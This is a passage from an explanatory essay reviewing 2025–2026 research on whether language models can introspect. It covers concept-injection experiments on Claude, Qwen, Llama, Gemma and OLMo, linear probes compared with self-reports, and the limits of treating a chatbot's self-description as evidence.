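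This is a single example, and the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The approximation could also have missed a carrying step. The evidence that the model used the path for the last digit is stronger, because the researchers intervened on it. When the model was inferring the year 1995 from a volume number in a journal citation, they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed to 1998.

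### Planted concepts

An explanation can also be accurate for the wrong reason, as when a model correctly describes itself as a transformer because it learned this from its training text. To test whether a report depends on the model's internal state, researchers can change that state and see whether the report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in October 2025) did this by inserting concepts into a model's internal state.

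To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought *before* mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

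At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also ran several controls:

- The same injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no.
- Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.
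- Inviting the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing gave a similar rate of 18%. The model therefore wasn't answering yes just to get a chance to mention the concept.

Most attempts still failed. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then described a calm ocean. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model gave just two answers out of 50 that suggested it had noticed the concept.

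### What the models detect

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers and named the concept in up to 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but the researchers ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

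"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept less, especially when they had injected the concept in later layers. They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Continued injection can then put the right word in the answer.

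Some of their controls were less reassuring. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this didn't happen, a strong injection led it to claim in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen still said "yes" more often about genuine injections than about any false claim at that layer, so a bias toward "yes" can't explain the whole effect there.

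In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B responsible for detecting injected concepts. Some features respond to injections in many directions and suppress later features that produce the default answer of no. For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected an injection of the difference between the two concepts' vectors in either direction. This is evidence against a single direction controlling the answer, because reversing an injection that pushed the model toward yes would then push it toward no.

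Training also affects these reports, so a model's denial that it detected an injection can reflect how it learned to talk about itself. Gemma's base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the finished assistant, removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's output probabilities showed signs of detection even when it answered "no".

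Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the strongest case for caution. In the original design, every injection makes the trial unusual, so a model could seem to detect injections just by noticing that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had seemed to detect injections, often reported injections on these trials too. They still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when "manipulated text" was offered as a separate answer.

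A simple rule that answers yes whenever the activations are unusually large could produce the same reports. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires the model to represent something *about* its own state, and that accuracy alone can't establish this. They don't conclude that models lack this ability, and they couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models. In a separate experiment, those models could name a planted concept and still copy out the sentence they had been reading, so they didn't simply mistake the concept for text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) favors a more positive reading, in which models, before answering, process information about an internal state and control whether they report it.

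### What a reliable report could add

Measurement can find things that a model fails to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. Early in training, a linear probe on the model's activations identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). After pretraining and some further training, the model reached 89.6% when the researchers made the change at layer 0, but only 37.7% when they made it at layer 6. The comparison favors the probe, which had labeled examples to learn from when the model did not. But the probe also reached 37.2% in the untrained network, so some of the information was there before the model had learned anything.

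*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for a planted pain state. The state changed a model's behavior, and researchers could read it from the activations where the answer forms. They could also train the model to name the state correctly every time. Without that training, the model reported the state barely more often than in matched controls.

Reliable reports would still be valuable because they could suggest where to look in a network with billions of weights, and they might help outsiders study models whose weights are private. Current reports are too patchy for either use. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm. If half of all trials have an injection, a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

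Researchers would also have to check that the report comes from the model's own state. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence. In one study, a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on examples of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between the models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report in that second study. So if networks converge, one model could describe another accurately without access to it, and an accurate self-description would be weaker evidence of introspection. The paper proposes testing whether a model's decisions and its reports about them use the same internal mechanisms.

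None of these experiments tests the kind of claim a model would have to make to answer the golden-ratio question. A planted concept changes the activations the model is using at that moment, whereas a layer's effective dimension depends on its responses to thousands of inputs, most of which are not in the conversation. If two chatbots both describe a golden spiral, they may simply have learned from the same essays.

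A chatbot's answer could still serve as a prediction. Someone could ask it to name one ratio, two layers and a tolerance, write these down, and then test them on models that nobody has checked yet. The chance of a match by luck would be 0.87%, the same as if a person had made the prediction, whether or not the chatbot had any insight into itself.
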